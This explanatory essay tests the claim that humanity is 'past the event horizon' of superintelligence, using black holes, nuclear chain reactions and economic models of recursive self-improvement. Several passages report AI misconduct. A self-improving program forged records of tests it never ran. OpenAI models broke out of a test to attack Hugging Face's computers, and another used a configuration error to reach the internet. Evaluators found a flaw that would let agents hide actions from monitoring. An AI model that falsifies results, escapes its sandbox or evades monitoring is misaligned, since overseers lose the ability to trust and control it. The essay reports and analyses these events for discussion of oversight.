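A larger black hole stretches a traveler less at its horizon, and a short formula explains why. For a body of length $L$ at distance $r$ from the center, the difference in pull between head and feet is about

$$\frac{2GML}{r^3}$$

The horizon's radius $r$ is proportional to the black hole's mass $M$, so the stretching at the horizon is proportional to $1/M^2$. A black hole with a thousand times the mass has one-millionth the stretching at its horizon.

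The table shows the stretching, in multiples of the Earth's gravity ($g$), for a traveler two meters tall who falls straight in from far away. The assumed limit for a human body is a difference of about 10 $g$ between head and feet.

| | 10 solar masses | 4 million solar masses |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the horizon | 30 km | 12 million km |
| Stretching at the horizon | 21 million $g$ | 0.0001 $g$ |
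| Distance from the center where stretching reaches 10 $g$ | 3,800 km | 280,000 km |
| Time from horizon to singularity, falling freely | 0.07 milliseconds | 26 seconds |
| Longest possible time | 0.15 milliseconds | 62 seconds |

Stretching kills the traveler thousands of kilometers outside the smaller black hole's horizon. At the larger black hole, it becomes dangerous only in the last tenth of a second before the traveler reaches the singularity.

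Some accounts add that a traveler who fires a rocket engine inside the horizon will die sooner. Lewis and Kwan (2007), in *No Way Back*, showed that this is not true in general. An engine can lengthen the remaining time, though only up to the maximum in the last row. *Prolonging The Inevitable* (2024) calls the mistake the "stop squirming" fallacy and explains that nobody who falls in from outside starts on the path with the longest time. The traveler in the table therefore has 26 seconds and not 62, and a well-chosen burst of the engine would help.

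Even a perfect point of no return can leave something to decide. A traveler inside a black hole can affect only how long it takes to reach the singularity, but Altman thinks much more is still open for us. He wants the industry to solve the alignment problem, which he describes as getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. If he thinks we can't go back, superintelligence itself is unavoidable, but whether it goes well is still undecided.

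In the summer of 2026, after Altman had said that the singularity had arrived, Nick Bostrom compared it to crossing an event horizon. He told Business Insider that it may be impossible to know exactly when we cross into the singularity, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* Someone falling into a black hole, he said, will at some point "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off forever from the rest of the universe, though to them "everything still seems the same as before."

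A traveler could cross the horizon of a large black hole without noticing, but would have plenty of warning at a small one. The analogy gives no basis for deciding which size to compare superintelligence with, so it can show that an unnoticed point of no return is possible but gives no reason to expect one. Bostrom didn't claim that we had crossed such a point. He saw "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but said that current systems can't keep learning. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job."

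Vinge thought people might miss the moment for a different reason. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes his 1993 remark that the event that sets off the singularity will probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. But people would still notice an unexpected event, if only afterward.

### Why no instrument can find the horizon

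The traveler can't detect the crossing for a deeper reason, which applies to black holes of every size. The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which no signal will *ever* get far away, so its position depends on everything that happens later.

For example, suppose a hollow shell with the mass of 4 million Suns is collapsing under its own weight, with a person at its center. The shell's gravity cancels out inside it, so the person feels no pull. The shell becomes a black hole when its radius shrinks to 12 million km, a distance light takes about 39 seconds to travel. If the person sends a flash of light 30 seconds before the shell reaches that size, the flash will reach the shell too late to escape. The person is therefore already inside the event horizon when they send the flash, although the shell is still too large to be a black hole and no experiment at the center could reveal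 anything unusual.

If an enormous explosion blows the shell outward again 20 seconds before the critical moment, the flash gets out. The person was therefore never inside a horizon, even though everything at the center was the same when the flash left.

This feature of horizons matters more for Altman's sentence than the painless crossing does. Whether someone is past an event horizon depends partly on what other things will do in the future. If humanity is like the person in the shell, then "we are past the event horizon" is partly a prediction that no company, government or accident will stop the process.

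The physicist Daryl Janzen goes further and argues that physicists have treated something inevitable as if it had already happened. In SciTechDaily's *New Theory Suggests We've Been Wrong About Black Holes for 60 Years*, he compares a collapsing star to a cup of coffee that cools toward room temperature but never quite reaches it. Seen from outside, he says, a black hole never finishes forming. Most physicists disagree, because general relativity predicts that someone falling with the matter crosses the horizon after a finite time by their own clock. Still, his warning applies rather well to Altman's use of the past tense, since even if superintelligence were certain to arrive, it would not follow that the decisive moment had passed.

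When physicists simulate a collision of black holes, they look for surfaces from which even light heading outward is converging at that moment, because they can't run the program until the end of time to see which signals escape. Under standard assumptions, it can be proved that such a surface always lies inside an event horizon, so physicists who find one can conclude that matter within it will not get out.

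### Whether Altman gave a trajectory

If a crossing can't be felt, the calm of daily life is not evidence against Altman's claim. He remarks that the approach to superintelligence is "much less weird than it seems like it should be." Someone who had crossed a large horizon might well say the same, but so would someone nowhere near one. To tell whether they have crossed, a traveler has to calculate it from the black hole's mass, their own position and speed, and a theory that connects them.

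Pilots make a calculation like this before every takeoff in an airliner. Above a certain speed, which they call V1, there is too little runway left to stop, so they continue even if an engine fails. The runway looks the same on both sides of V1. The crew know when they have passed it because they have worked it out in advance from the weight of the aircraft, the length of the runway and how well the brakes perform. (Altman's own second image, the takeoff that "has started," describes an aircraft that is still below V1 and could stop.)

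Altman gives no calculation of this kind. He describes feedback loops but says almost nothing about how strong they are or where the limit lies. Several of his key claims are conditional. He writes that progress will speed up a lot if researchers can do a decade's work in a year and if robots can run their own supply chain. These claims may turn out to be right, and they are reasons to take rapid progress seriously, but they don't show whether anyone could still stop it.

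The only number in Altman's argument about research is a two- or threefold gain in productivity, self-reported by scientists. Even if the figure is accurate, the gain might happen only once. A laboratory that becomes three times as fast will stay at that speed unless its discoveries make it faster again, and Altman doesn't estimate how much faster. Even a large estimate wouldn't establish a point of no return, because a laboratory that works a hundred times as fast can still close.

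Kahn thought that research published a few weeks before the essay supported Altman. A team from the company Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune had built what they called the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that writes software and also rewrites itself. Each round went as follows:

1. The program took a standard test of coding ability.
2. It examined the records of its own performance and proposed one change to its code.
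3. It made the change, and the new version took the test.
4. Versions that worked went into an archive, including those that scored lower than their parent, and the next round could start from any of them.

After 80 generations, the score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on one test and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on another. The best program designed by people scored 16 percent on the second test. The changes still helped when the researchers replaced the underlying language model.

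This is real self-improvement, and it goes beyond a chess program that practices against itself. But the result about replacing the model also indicates that the program improved only the tools and procedures around a language model, while the model itself stayed as people had trained it. The researchers also ran the program in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and could read every change. It sometimes forged records of tests it had never run, and they caught it because it couldn't alter the log of its changes. Kahn concluded that Altman "may indeed be right." The experiment supports the claim that AI can take part in improving AI. But it is evidence against the claim that people can't turn back, since the researchers could see what was happening and could end the run whenever they liked.

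The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected to a different part of the essay. He thought Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Altman's metaphor is odd for a reassuring essay, because a smooth crossing has no bearing on what comes after it. The traveler who falls into the large black hole crosses the horizon much more gently than the other traveler but meets the same end.

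### Klainerman's objection

Klainerman has spent years on the stability of black holes, the question of whether a slightly disturbed black hole settles down again. He accepts the horizon as an image for the moment when a system can improve itself autonomously. His objection to Altman mostly concerns whether AI has reached that moment.

He thinks it hasn't, and distinguishes several achievements that people group together as self-improvement. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go using a fixed learning method that people had set. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further, since some of its changes to itself make it better at making changes. AlphaEvolve improves algorithms, including some that its developers use to train the language model it runs on. In his view, none of these comes close to a "self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence."

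He uses an example from biology to explain what is missing. Chemists have been trying for seventy years to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. They can produce many of the components, but the processes have to sustain each other, and a reaction that works in isolation may fail when the other ingredients are present. In one experiment on the fatty molecules that form cell membranes, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield. He thinks AI is at a similar stage, with impressive components that people still have to direct and combine.

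The comparison is useful because it separates having the parts of a loop from having a loop that runs by itself. It is a weaker guide to how hard the remaining step will be. Chemists have to start from nonliving matter and get nothing that works until nearly every part does, whereas AI developers start with systems that already work and can hand over one task at a time while people do the rest.

Klainerman also asks what "loss function" would lead to calculus or quantum mechanics. A loss function is the score that training is designed to minimize. He doubts that minimizing a fixed score could produce a new framework of ideas, though he accepts that optimization can yield unexpected abilities within a prescribed space of possibilities. One reply is that natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and people with the resulting brains invented calculus. Klainerman would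 probably not accept this, because he doubts that physical processes in the brain fully explain the mind.

The objection succeeds only in part against Altman. He had already conceded that present systems don't improve themselves autonomously, as Klainerman acknowledges in a note. A point of no return can also come well before the process it makes unavoidable. The person in the collapsing shell is past the horizon while there is still no black hole, so the absence of self-sustaining improvement doesn't prove that people can still prevent it. Klainerman does show that nobody can cite such improvement as evidence that we have passed the point of no return.

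A technology can also be irreversible without being autonomous. The world's electricity supply would fail within days without constant human work, yet no country could give up electricity without disaster. Similarly, AI research may be very hard to stop even if it continues to depend on people.

### The off switch and the pauses of 2026

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the idea that there is no way back: "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to." He adds that greed is the main reason we don't.

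Marcus's test case is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He points out that a person at OpenAI started the test, and that either a physical barrier between the test machines and the internet or the filters OpenAI normally applies would have prevented the attack. He admits that this is poorly controlled AI but denies that it is uncontrollable. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, whom The Week quotes from Forbes, agreed that AI was advancing unusually fast but saw no sign of "a runaway cycle beyond human control" or that "we've passed a point of no return."

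Altman may not disagree with them. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) contrasted his idea of the singularity with Kurzweil's, and described Altman's as a transformation that begins while people are still in control. If that description is right, the point he thinks we have passed is not the one at which people lose control of the machines.

OpenAI then provided some evidence about stopping when it announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to release. According to another Fortune article (2026), OpenAI's largest planned runs were still on hold then, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research."

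The second pause was broader. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, which the company disclosed on 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their closed environments. They found several, which the company says it repaired.

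Taken literally, these pauses are incompatible with being inside a black hole, where nobody can stay at a fixed distance from the center even for an instant. Outside, a ship can hover for as long as its fuel lasts. The acceleration that its engine must provide is

$$a = \frac{GM}{r^2\sqrt{1 - r_s/r}}$$

where $r_s$ is the radius of the horizon. As $r$ gets close to $r_s$ the square root approaches zero, so the required thrust grows without limit, and at the horizon no engine is strong enough. A developer that can stop for eleven days is hovering, at some expense.

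The pauses therefore refute the strongest reading of Altman's sentence, at least for OpenAI in 2026. They are much weaker evidence that the world could stop, because one company halted its own work for less than a month in all, for its own reasons, and expected to resume. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters in August that the company also had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI," according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* judged that a pause would work only with an "improbable consensus" among leading AI companies worldwide, most of which seek profits.

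Marcus's argument also assumes that people know when to use the switch. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate the safety of AI systems, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. One would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it relies on, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

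### Physical impossibility and lock-in

The "if" and the "we" in Marcus's sentence make it weaker than it sounds. No law of physics keeps the data centers running, but the people who could turn them off are spread across many companies and countries, and each may have good reasons not to go first. In this situation, called lock-in, an alternative is physically possible but nobody is in a position to choose it.

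A ship with a weak engine is a better image for lock-in than the event horizon. Suppose a ship is falling straight toward the black hole of 4 million solar masses and is ten horizon radii from the center, about 13 minutes before it crosses the horizon. To miss the black hole, it would have to be moving sideways at roughly 60,000 km per second. An engine that accelerates it at 5 $g$ can add only about 40 km per second in that time, so the crew can no more escape than if they were already inside. But their point of no return depends on the means they have, unlike the horizon, which is the same for everybody. A far stronger engine would save them at this distance, but no engine could once they had crossed the horizon.

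Economic lock-in comes partly from competition. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and superintelligence arrives anyway. Agreement becomes harder as the number of developers grows. If ten developers each had a 90 percent chance of stopping and decided independently, the chance that all ten would stop would be only about 35 percent. Real developers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. A treaty that made each promise depend on the others could raise the odds that they all stop, and suspicion could lower those odds.

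Political lock-in grows with dependence. Once hospitals, banks and ministries have rebuilt their work around AI systems and lost the staff who used to do it, switching the systems off would hurt voters immediately, while the benefit would be avoiding a disaster that might never have happened. Military lock-in may be the hardest to escape, because a state that gives up a decisive weapon may not survive a rival that keeps it. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990, which showed that a state can give up such weapons but did not reduce other countries' arsenals. OpenAI's pauses are similar evidence on a much smaller scale.

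Farming is probably the best evidence that lock-in can be as binding as physics. Most estimates put the world's population before farming at no more than about ten million. As people began to grow crops, their numbers increased, and after some generations there were too many of them to live by hunting and gathering. A single family could still return to foraging, but if everyone had tried, most would have starved. No physical law prevented a return, and probably no one noticed when it became impossible. With more than eight billion people alive, a return is now about as impossible as anything in history can be.

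This example has the two features that make the event horizon an attractive image, since the crossing went unnoticed and nobody could undo it. An observer at the time might have recognized the crossing by comparing the number of people with the number wild food could support. For AI, the corresponding facts would include how much the economy depends on the systems, how many developers could continue if the others stopped, and what governments would pay to prevent it.

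But some lock-in that looks permanent can be reversed. By the 1980s, manufacturers worldwide depended on chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators and spray cans. After scientists found that these gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut their production, and later to end almost all of it. It helped that few firms made the gases and that substitutes were available. A change may still be reversible even if undoing it takes much more effort than making it did, as with the physical effect called hysteresis.

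Unlike an event horizon, lock-in also depends on what people believe about it. The black hole in the example has a radius of 12 million km whatever the crew think. A company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to continue, and its rivals reason the same way, so each can be right about the others even if all of them would prefer to stop. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that safety, and not business pressure, must determine how fast his company moves, which is a choice he still has. When the head of a leading company also announces that we have passed the horizon, competitors and governments who believe him have less reason to try to stop, which makes the announcement a little more likely to come true.

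## Nuclear chain reactions and critical mass

Alan Turing compared the mind to an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor, fifteen years before Good wrote of an intelligence explosion. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) was discussing an objection he took from Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. He suggested that a machine might respond to an idea and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. In a small pile, a neutron from outside likewise causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would very likely keep growing "until the whole pile is destroyed."

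Turing thought most human minds were "sub-critical," meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were "super-critical" and might turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical, but he didn't answer or say how to count ideas. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

Good's word "explosion" fits this picture because a bomb and a reactor run on the same reaction, although Good defined the word only by its pace. In Turing's version, ideas multiply while the mind stays the same, whereas Good's machines design better machines, which is more like a reactor that rebuilds itself as it runs.

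### The multiplication factor

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fission releases two or three more neutrons. Some of them escape from the pile, other atoms absorb some without splitting, and the rest cause new fissions. The multiplication factor, $k$, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After $n$ generations, each fission at the start has led to

$$k^n$$

fissions in the latest generation.

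| $k$ | After 100 generations | After 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | Practically zero |
| 0.9994 | 0.94 | 0.002 |
| 1.0006 | 1.06 | 400 |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | $10^{43}$, if the fuel lasted |

Size matters because fission produces neutrons throughout the material, but they can escape only through its surface. A sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume but only four times the surface area, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. A bare sphere of uranium-235 reaches $k = 1$ at about 50 kg, which is its critical mass. The same amount of metal rolled into a thin sheet would be far below critical.

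### Chicago Pile-1

The first reactor is the main example in two works by Yudkowsky. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi stacked uranium and graphite in layers in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that $k$ would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. Wooden rods covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium kept $k$ below 1 while the team finished layer 57.

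On the morning of 2 December 1942, Fermi had the last control rod pulled about halfway out of the pile. He predicted where the neutron count would level off, and he was right. The team pulled the rod out a little further several times, and each time the count rose and leveled off again. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would not level off. It then doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold.

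The leveling off follows from the same arithmetic. A few uranium atoms split without being hit, so the pile always has a small supply of new neutrons, say $S$ in each generation. Adding up those neutrons and all their surviving descendants gives

$$S(1 + k + k^2 + \cdots) = \frac{S}{1-k}$$

When $k$ is 0.9, the count settles at ten times the supply, and when $k$ is 0.99, it settles at a hundred times. At $k = 1$ it never settles. Physicists can therefore find the critical point without reaching it by plotting 1 divided by the count as they add layers and extending the line to zero. Yakovenko used the same method on world population, where zero implied an infinite number of people and was never reached. In a pile, zero means only that the count will stop leveling off, and the Chicago pile reached it.

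The final value of $k$ was 1.0006. The number of generations needed to double at that value is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.0006} \approx 1{,}155$$

Two minutes divided by 1,155 is about 0.1 seconds per generation.

### Delayed neutrons

Most neutrons in a graphite pile cause the next fission, or disappear, within about a thousandth of a second. The average time is much longer, about a tenth of a second, because about 0.6 percent of neutrons are delayed. The fragments of split atoms emit these neutrons anywhere from a fraction of a second to a minute or more after the fission. Physicists call the rest prompt neutrons.

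Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the pile's $k$ was only 0.9946 for prompt neutrons alone, so they could not sustain the reaction by themselves. Each delayed neutron started a chain of about 185 neutrons that soon died out, leaving behind about 1.1 delayed neutrons to start the next chains. Every round had to wait for the delayed neutrons, which gave Fermi plenty of time to push a rod back in.

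If $k$ had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, nobody could have reacted in time. Yudkowsky says the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. If each generation took a thousandth of a second, the doubling time would be closer to one second, but the count would still multiply by about $10^{15}$ in a minute if the pile survived that long. Yudkowsky puts $k$ at around 2.3 in a nuclear bomb.

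In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasize how narrow the margin is. A reactor does nothing useful until $k$ reaches 1, and if $k$ goes about 0.65 percent higher, they write, "it explodes." This is too simple, because what happens past that point depends on how the reaction changes its own $k$. Many universities have TRIGA research reactors, which operators take past this point on purpose. The fuel heats up within milliseconds, the heat lowers $k$, and the power drops again before anything melts. At Chernobyl in 1986, boiling in the cooling water raised $k$ instead, and the surge in power destroyed the reactor.

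### Finding a threshold in advance

A critical threshold is a much more useful analogy for forecasters than an event horizon. No instrument can detect an event horizon, whereas $k$ depends only on the pile's current state. Physicists can measure $k$ while it is below 1, predict when it will reach 1, and check the prediction as it rises.

Crossing the threshold is also reversible. When the control rods go back in, $k$ falls below 1 and the reaction slows. Even without rods, the reaction ends when the fuel runs out or is blown apart. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima split less than 2 percent of its uranium before the explosion scattered the rest.

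Yudkowsky drew the more worrying lesson that someone who knew only how 56 layers behaved would have been badly wrong to assume that 57 would behave much the same. He wrote the 2008 post during a debate with Robin Hanson, who expected AI to follow the pattern of earlier changes in economic growth. One reader objected that Hanson was in Fermi's position because he had an established theory and a definite prediction. Another replied that Fermi had described an exact mechanism and confirmed it by experiment, while Hanson was extrapolating roughly from a few historical events. Both comments are fair. The pile shows that a small change in a cause can have a huge effect, but each side in an argument can claim to have predicted it.

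Fermi's advance knowledge also came from a good theory of neutrons, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. Even a good theory can have gaps. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which the bomb was far more powerful than its designers expected because a form of lithium they had assumed to be inert took part in the reaction. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also casts doubt on early warning. According to the paper, experts start from such different assumptions about AI research that new data may not settle their disagreements, so an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or rule out.

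### Discoveries are not alike

The obvious counterpart to the neutron in AI research is an improvement that leads to further improvements. The two differ because each discovery is distinct and happens only once, while neutrons are identical. The material and shape of the pile determine what a neutron will do on average. Yudkowsky acknowledged the difference in 2008, noting that a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly. He suggested that if improvements triggered others regularly enough, you could "blur your eyes a bit" and still ask what an improvement does on average.

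In 2013 he added that he intended no argument by analogy and was only starting with a simple process before a more complicated one. He then used the pile to label three positions:

- In the "intelligence fizzle," $k$ is below 1. Easy discoveries run out, and a million copies of John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one.
- In the "intelligence combustion," $k$ is just above 1. AI speeds up the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, and people have some time to react.
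- In the "intelligence explosion," prompt $k$ is far above 1. An AI improves itself by rewriting its software or getting hold of more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

The chip factory is the most useful part of the comparison, because it corresponds to a delayed neutron. Some improvements in AI feed back quickly through software, while others feed back through revenue, construction and new hardware, which takes years. A feedback loop that needs the slow improvements to sustain itself can't grow much faster than they allow, just as the reaction in the Chicago pile couldn't grow much faster than its delayed neutrons allowed.

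The analogy's main weakness is that research often gets harder as it goes on. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, starting with the low-hanging ones. Economists have found the same pattern in industries from farming to computer chips, where steady progress has required more and more researchers. In a pile, this would correspond to $k$ falling as the reaction proceeds. That makes AI research more like the TRIGA reactor than an ideal chain reaction, but we can't infer from this how far the reaction gets before it slows.

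### Estimates for AI research

In September 2026 nine economists tried to calculate whether the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the loop in two steps. Better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same computing power, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They speak of a "self-sustaining acceleration" when progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. According to their model, this happens if

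$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of AI on research} \times \text{effect of algorithms on AI} > 1$$

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent change in another.

They estimate the first factor from past growth. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled every year, and so have the staff and computing power used to find them, so the return on research effort is about 1. The third factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple the research effort, so each point would have to raise it by roughly 15 percent.

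The middle factor is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to 9 percent per point. That leaves the loop below the threshold, which would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

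Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. The other uncertainties could push it over. They also list an estimate that algorithms have improved tenfold a year, not threefold. With research inputs still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, less than the 9 percent they observed. (Inputs may have grown faster as well. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months.)

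The 9 percent is also an average over about a year and a half, and the authors expect the true figure to be rising. If it rose steadily from zero to produce that fourfold gain, it would now be about 17 percent, already past the threshold. If the gain was only twofold, the same calculation gives about 9 percent, well below the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

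Bottlenecks would reduce the return to research. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and more capable AI doesn't supply it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that allowing for this cuts the effective return about threefold, to below 1. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to measure the effect. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may help with only part of the work. If an algorithm has two steps that need the same amount of computation, and AI eliminates the computation needed for one, the total only halves. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI could also improve the other step.

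In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply less than twice as strong. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's reasons: AI can still automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, further progress will need exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. Naam added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. Both estimates imply that the loop is too weak, but they differ too much about how far it falls short for either to be a measurement in Fermi's sense.

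### What falling below the threshold would mean

The number 1 means different things in a reactor and in the economists' model. In a reactor, a chain reaction stays at the same strength when $k$ is exactly 1 and grows exponentially when $k$ is higher. In the economists' model, a loop at exactly 1 already produces exponential growth, and above 1 the growth rate itself rises. Their threshold resembles the exponent $n$ in the growth law $dx/dt = kx^n$, where any fixed value above 1 makes $x$ reach infinity in finite time. With a loop below 1, AI would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. Calling such research "subcritical" could mislead people into expecting it to die out.

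A closer counterpart to $k$ comes from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He asks what happens to a small extra gain in AI capability, much as Turing asked what happens to an extra neutron. His answer depends on the ratio

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of research, $\chi$ is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and $\sigma$ is how quickly research gets harder. If $R$ is above 1, the extra gain leads to a larger one in the next round. If $R$ is below 1, it fades.

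Burtsev's model includes a delay that limits the speed of the process no matter how much research a laboratory does. If $R$ is 2 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, an extra gain can't double in less than six months. In the model, $R$ can also rise above 1 and later fall back as research gets harder.

He has no measurements of $R$, so his scenarios only illustrate the mathematics. He assumes that without feedback, AI would take 24 years to reach broad human-level competence, and by the same equation it would take 96 years to reach superintelligence. Feedback that never brings $R$ up to 1 shortens the 96 years to 74. In another scenario, $R$ goes slightly above 1 and drops back before AI reaches human level, and superintelligence arrives after 25 years. A feedback loop can therefore have a large effect even if it sustains itself only briefly or not at all.

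### Whether the loop is getting stronger

People who expect faster progress often accept that the loop was weak in the past. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, and he expected progress to speed up further. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half of the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time.

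Smith also describes a later METR report on Anthropic, which found that the company's progress had accelerated in late 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. This seems to contradict Naam, but METR used Anthropic's own capability index and data that outsiders can't check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers a different reason to expect a change. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to extraordinary in a few years by combining persistence with a large supply of easy discoveries.

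Several forecasters moved their forecasts to earlier dates after the METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under half. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse writes that Anthropic has acknowledged that its progress may be twice as fast as in 2024–2025, and concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement.

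This inference lacks a step that Fermi's experiment included. The neutron count rose every time his team pulled out the rod, even while the pile was below critical. Fermi could tell this rise from a self-sustaining reaction because he then left the rod in place and waited to see whether the count leveled off. AI companies, by contrast, keep adding chips and staff. By the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the number of AI chips in the world has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading companies two- or threefold. METR's finding that AI caused most of an acceleration is good evidence that the loop is stronger than it was, but showing that it sustains itself would require knowing what would happen if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

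### Control rods for AI research

Computing power is the closest thing AI research has to a control rod, because people can count chips and refuse to build data centers. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A limit on computing power would slow AI more if new algorithms need larger computers to work well, and some evidence suggests that they do. If so, progress in software would eventually stall on a fixed supply of chips, as a reactor does when its fuel runs low.

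Yudkowsky pointed out that if you push a cadmium rod into a heap of uranium, "the bricks will not try to shove the rod back out." An AI system with goals of its own might try to get around an obstacle to its improvement, and so might the company that profits from it. This difference could matter more than any of the numbers, because someone who limits AI research may have to outwit an opponent, while Fermi only had to understand his pile.

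A last complication is that parts of a system can each be below the threshold but exceed it together. Two 30 kg lumps of uranium are safe when far apart, but together they exceed the critical mass. The first atomic bomb used in war worked by firing one piece of uranium into another. Burtsev shows that AI laboratories can behave the same way when they learn from each other. Suppose that each unit of improvement at one laboratory leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units at a rival, and vice versa. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but the pair is above it, at 1.1. Measuring only the effects within one laboratory would give 0.7 and wrongly suggest that improvement was dying out.

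## Changes of phase

A phase transition is a change in the large-scale state of a system at a particular value of some condition, called the control variable. When water cools at ordinary pressure, the control variable is temperature and the threshold is 0 °C. Water is liquid slightly above this temperature, but its stable form slightly below it is a solid that floats and can bear a person's weight. The molecules and the forces between them are the same in both states, and only the arrangement of the molecules differs.

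Some transitions are abrupt. Freezing a kilogram of water at 0 °C requires removing as much heat as cooling it from 80 °C to 0 °C, but the temperature stays constant during freezing. The volume jumps by about 9 percent. Boiling at ordinary pressure is also abrupt, since steam takes up about 1,600 times as much room as the same mass of water. At higher pressures the difference in volume between liquid and vapor shrinks, and at 374 °C and about 218 atmospheres it disappears. Transitions without a jump are continuous. Magnetized iron, for instance, loses its magnetism gradually as it heats up and has none left at 770 °C.

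A continuous transition is easier to forecast than an abrupt one because, as it approaches, fluctuations grow and the system takes longer to settle after a disturbance. For example, a fluid near the point where liquid and vapor merge turns milky, because patches of higher and lower density become large enough to scatter light. Freezing is abrupt, and water at 1 °C shows no comparable sign that it is about to happen.

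### Supercooling and hysteresis

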